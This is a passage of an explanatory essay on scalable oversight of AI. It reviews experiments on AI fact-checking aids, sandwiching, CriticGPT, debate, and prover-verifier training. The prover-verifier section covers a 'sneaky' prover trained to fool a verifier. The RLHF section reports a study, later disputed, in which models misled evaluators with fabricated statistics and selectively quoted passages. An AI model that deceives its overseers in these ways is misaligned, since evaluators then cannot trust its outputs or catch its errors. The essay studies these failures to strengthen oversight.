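The errors should be the model's own, and the same share of labels should be wrong in every group. Before the main experiment, the researchers would pay other people to check labels as carefully as they can with each display, and record their speed and accuracy. This would measure how easy it is to check labels with each display, independently of the main results. If people in the main experiment miss errors that the careful checkers found quickly, the display makes checking possible but does not get people to do it. If the careful checkers missed the errors too, the display lacks the necessary information,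 and encouraging people to think harder is unlikely to help.

The experiment would need about 800 people, or about 100 for each of the eight displays (the original and seven variations). That would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference if each person judged 40 birds, eight of them mislabelled, and error-detection rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between people.

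## Using these designs to oversee more capable AI systems

Most of the experiments so far gave people tasks they could do without the AI, even if less accurately. Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight, is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge without help.

The problem matters for building AI as well as for using it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people rate wrong answers highly, training makes such answers more common.

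When an AI is much better at a task than the person overseeing it, errors are rare. If the AI is right 99% of the time and people replace the answers they reject, then by the earlier formula they lower its accuracy unless their error-detection rate is more than 99 times their false-rejection rate. If each rejection leads to a careful second review instead, a false rejection takes extra time but need not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

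The remaining errors are also likely to be subtler, because a capable model no longer makes the obvious ones. And the material may be too long or technical for anyone to read in full, such as a large program or a record of thousands of actions by an AI agent. The person then sees only a selection, often one made by the AI being judged.

### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues is relevant to these problems because its AI was more accurate than the people it assisted. The experiment used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Specially trained raters established which sentences were accurate.

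The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, by now an old model, that the researchers had trained to check one sentence at a time:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, which must match the search results word for word.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim.
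5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters without help were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote among several raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5% and the raters' majority vote on 71.3%. Leaving these sentences to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the others gave an accuracy of 89.3%. This is complementary performance, because the combination was more accurate than either the AI or the raters alone.

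This arrangement doesn't catch errors that the AI makes confidently. The reported percentages imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 doubtful sentences that went to people. Nobody reviewed the other 125, so even if people had judged all 280 perfectly, combined accuracy would have been no higher than about 93.5%.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

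Jain and colleagues then tested which parts of the AI's output help people with the doubtful sentences. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. All raters could search the web themselves. One group had no other help, one also saw the AI's search results, and another saw the search results with the selected quotations. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, sometimes with the quotations. The last group saw an AI-written debate, with one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

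The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences. The 45% figure is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| Display | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
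| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Jain and colleagues also print 69.3% for the group without assistance, but only 67.3% fits the two figures beside it.

Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023). The improvement came from sentences on which the AI's verdict was right (*p* = 0.009). Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, which was not a significant increase. The experiment therefore shows that evidence can help people agree with a correct AI without making them more likely to share its mistakes, but it does not show that evidence helps people catch wrong verdicts.

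Adding the reasoning and the verdict removed that protection. People agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and when its verdict was wrong they did much worse than people without assistance (*p* < 0.001). If a rating that contradicts the AI counts as a rejection, sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.9 without assistance, 1.2 with quotations, and 1.0 with quotations, reasoning and verdict. The criterion *c* rose from about 0.1 without assistance to 0.6 with all three, so the main effect of the verdict was to make people less willing to contradict the AI.

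All the displays slowed people down. But search results alone slowed them most and did not improve their accuracy, so extra time is unlikely to explain the benefit of the quotations. Chance is a more serious possibility, because the researchers tested nine displays against no assistance and only one showed a significant gain.

Paying people for accuracy did not stop them from over-relying on the AI when they saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict. In further groups, people could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised their accuracy without assistance from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences that the AI had misjudged (*p* = 0.049). People who could earn the bonus were right 72.4% of the time with the quotations and 68.9% without assistance, so the advantage of the quotations was no longer significant (*p* = 0.348).

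### How practice changed the result

To measure how quotations affect a majority vote, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings per sentence from 264 people, some of whom had taken part before. Individually, they were right on 75.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. Combining this vote with the AI's confident verdicts raised accuracy on the full set of sentences to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the earlier combination with unassisted raters (*p* = 0.001).

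Much of that two-point gain may come from practice. The unassisted ratings came from the first experiment, when fewer people had experience with the task. In a later round, practised raters without assistance were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, almost as many as people with quotations had been. Combined accuracy in that round was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004).

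Sending doubtful cases to people helped more consistently than any display did, since people and the AI together were more accurate than the AI alone in every round. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences they reported results on. The benefit also depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and on people doing better than the AI on those cases. Both conditions need rechecking whenever the model changes.

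### Questioning an assistant that people cannot trust

In a real case of scalable oversight, the right answer may be unknown, which makes it hard to test whether a method works. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching to address this problem. Researchers choose a task on which the AI is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and the experts score the results at the end.

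In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in which known correct answers replaced the experts. Participants chatted freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic, far weaker than current models. Some answered exam questions on subjects ranging from school to professional level. Others had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

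| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant were about ten percentage points more accurate than the model alone, although they could not rely on what it told them. The participants' methods resemble some of the designs in earlier sections. For the stories, they asked the assistant to quote the passage that contained the answer, then looked for it in the text. One participant wrote that this "allowed me to fact-check the assistant". For the exam questions, they asked for facts and definitions before mentioning the question. Alternatively, they asked whether each option was true or false, restarting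 the conversation between options to reveal inconsistent answers.

These checks were weaker for the exam questions, because participants had no text to check the assistant's claims against. They sometimes accepted false statements that sounded plausible. Of their group answers given with the maximum confidence of 99%, only 81% were right on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant in each group who had done very well alone (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories), because they did not need the assistant's knowledge. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, so they could see which methods worked. Someone overseeing an AI on unsolved problems would not get that feedback. The study measured the accuracy of final answers, not how often people rejected a particular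 wrong answer.

### Critics that point out faults

Many of the displays that fail contain no evidence against a wrong answer. A critic is a model that supplies such evidence, by reading another model's answer and describing what is wrong with it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a critic of computer code that OpenAI built from the GPT-4 family of models, which is now old. They trained it as follows:

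1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
2. The critic wrote several critiques of the code. A critique quotes parts of the code and comments on each quotation.
3. The contractors, who knew about the inserted bugs, rated the critiques.
4. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and the researchers trained the critic to get high predicted ratings.

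In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it only checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted the check and pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer who missed the error can quickly confirm it after reading the critique.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors without it. They did not find more problems than CriticGPT alone, but they deleted some of its false or trivial complaints. Their reviews still contained more such complaints than unaided reviews.

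A critic that lists more problems catches more bugs and also invents more of them. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and picked the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + *k* × number of quoted passages.

A larger *k* favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms would work best in training.

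The main tests used only code with known bugs, so they cannot show how often a critique would persuade someone to reject sound code. In a test closer to ordinary use, the researchers ran the critic on a large number of ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

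The comparison suggests that critics find errors that people overlook, but the two groups of answers differed because the 24% refers only to answers that the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than average. Some contractors may also have accepted a complaint because it sounded convincing. In the other 76% of cases, the contractors decided that the critic had not found a serious problem, so a person who followed every critique would reject many good answers.

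McAleese and colleagues note that their code samples were short and do not represent the work of the AI agents expected in future. An agent may work through many files over hours, and a reviewer may be able to spot a mistake only by comparing two distant parts of the record. A critic that quotes both parts would save the reviewer a long search. If the critic misses the mistake, the reviewer may take the lack of a warning as evidence that the work is correct, just as people in the image-patch experiment became more confident in labels that did not change.

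### Debate before a judge who has not seen the text

In a debate, two people or AI systems defend different answers and a judge chooses between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find them alone. Debate also addresses one-sided selection of evidence, since either debater can show the judge a passage that the other left out.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes an experiment in which judges had less information than the debaters. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is correct only half the time. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy and needed less information to decide. When the debaters were people, who argued more skillfully than AI models, accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultancies. This suggests that an adviser with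 no opponent becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

Debate seems to help mainly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that most studies with positive results used questions about a story, and that the arguments were mainly verified quotations from it. The judge could therefore trust that the quoted words were real. Jain and colleagues conclude from the same literature that debate helps little when the judge knows as much as the debaters, and that adding turns does not help.

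Their own debate display fits this pattern. Raters could search the web, so the AI had less of an information advantage. With debate, raters were right on 64.9% of the doubtful sentences, compared with 67.3% without assistance, which was not a significant difference. Debate avoided the over-reliance that a single argument with a verdict produced, but raters also failed to benefit when the AI was right. This was not a strong test, because the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as with the next longest display.

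It is less clear how much debate can help a judge who has all the information but lacks the skill to use it. An objection to a mathematical argument may not help someone who cannot follow the argument, unless it points to a step they can check.

### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

A developer can train the model to write answers that are easier to check, instead of adding an aid to a finished answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this ease of checking legibility, and they found that ordinary training can make answers much less legible. At OpenAI, they trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

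The researchers then trained models with a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores how convincing they are. They wanted the game to approach two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover writes correct solutions, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to deceive it.

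In each round of the game, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the original model and from provers in earlier rounds. The prover then learns to write solutions that convince the verifier, which should be correct in its helpful role and wrong in its "sneaky" role.

Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is:

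- *V′*, if *V′* is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky);
- −*V′*, if *V′* is positive but the solution does not suit the role;
- −1, if *V′* is zero or negative.

The prover therefore gets no reward for a correct solution that the verifier rates as less convincing than average. Over several rounds, the verifier is shown increasingly subtle mistakes and becomes harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that hold up under closer checking.

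To test whether the solutions also became easier for people to judge, the researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, four of whom they excluded for doing no better than guessing. Participants saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and had 45 seconds for each, without scratch paper or a calculator. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as its training progressed. By the end of training, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model had.

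The helpful prover, which was trained to give checkable solutions, solved fewer problems than the model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correct answers. They call this loss a "legibility tax." A developer might avoid some of it by letting the model reason in any form and then write a separate, checkable proof.

Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. With equal computing power, the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues say poor settings might explain both failures, but they also suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check a solution at all. If so, people could also become unable to check solutions as models improve.

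The method needs problems with known answers, because the verifier has to be told which solutions are correct. It also produces a model that is good at deception. In a pilot study, ten people were less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions from later rounds than those from earlier ones. Some of the later solutions went wrong only when turning words into equations. The researchers warn that the study may be flawed, because the participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have been tired or practised by the end. Still, an aid that works on a cooperative model's solutions may not work on those of a model that has learned to hide its mistakes.

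### When training rewards convincing evidence

RLHF could train a model to hide its mistakes even if nobody intends that. Raters approve answers that look right, so a model can get approval by making wrong answers more convincing. It might choose quotations that favour its answer, invent supporting figures or avoid the kinds of error that people usually notice. Any design that depends on the model for evidence would then become less reliable as training continued.

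*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and defended its answers in writing, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The other wrote short programs, which ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check. The students could write and run their own tests.

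The table shows over-reliance before and after RLHF, on questions where both versions of the model were wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. Before RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or based on irrelevant evidence. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and people found the models' invented evidence more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with fabricated statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, which persuaded the evaluator. In other cases it quoted real fragments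 of the passage that favoured the wrong answer, so looking up the quotation did not expose the mistake.

Evaluators were as careful after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages, spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds compared with 540), and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's programs were harder to read after RLHF, and some incorrect ones passed all of the three to five tests the evaluator wrote.

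Later work casts serious doubt on these figures. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and very easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The programming experiment's design is another limitation. It rewarded programs for passing simple tests, not for winning people's approval, so it is unsurprising that the model learned to pass simple tests.

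The increases in the table should therefore not be used to estimate what RLHF does to current models. In the blog version of the review, Chandna and colleagues say they do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. It remains uncertain how often this happens and how much harder it makes errors to catch.

### Checks that do not depend on the model

One reply to this objection is that some evidence can be checked without trusting the model. A computer can compare a quotation with its source, run a program on test cases or verify a formal proof, whatever the model's reasons for producing them. The reply is strong when such a check covers the whole question, but often the check covers only part of it and the person has to judge the rest.

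| What the AI provides | What software can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation | The words occur in the source | Whether the source is right, and whether other passages contradict it |
| A program | It gives the right results on the test cases | Whether it works on other inputs |
| A formal proof | Each step follows from the rules | Whether the proved statement is the one that the person needed |
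| A criticism of code | The program fails in the way described, if someone can reproduce it | Whether the critic missed other faults |
| A summary of a long record | The actions it mentions are in the record | Whether it left out something important |
| A forecast or a value judgement | Usually only the facts behind it | Whether the conclusion is right |

A proof comes closest to a complete check, like a path drawn through a maze. Tests are weaker because they cover only some inputs, and a model can learn which inputs people tend to try. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the full collection. Tests the model has not trained on, written by someone else or generated at random, are harder to exploit, but they still can't cover every input of a large program.

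A quotation is even weaker evidence when the AI chooses it. Jain and colleagues' assistant could quote only text from its search results, but the raters could not tell from the quotations what the AI had left out. The raters could search the web themselves, whereas someone reviewing an agent's long record may have only the excerpts that the agent or another model selected.

The test for one-sided citations, which runs a second search that ignores the AI's answer, can be adapted to such records. A separate program searches the record using only the instructions given to the agent, not the agent's account of its work. If both systems come from the same developer or learned from similar data, they may overlook the same problems, so the second search is not fully independent.

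Random selection avoids this difficulty because neither system can influence which cases people see. It would be useful to add to the arrangement that Jain and colleagues tested, in which nobody examined the AI's confident verdicts. Experts could check 300 of these verdicts, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's reasons. With an error rate of about 7.6%, as in that study, they could estimate the rate to within about three percentage points.

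A random sample is much less useful for finding rare faults. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 300 actions has a 26% chance of including at least one, so reviewers need a critic or another tool to point them to suspicious cases. They can test the tool with planted faults, much as designers can test citations with answers known to be wrong. Some of the planted faults should be ones the tool misses, to show whether the lack of a warning makes people stop looking.
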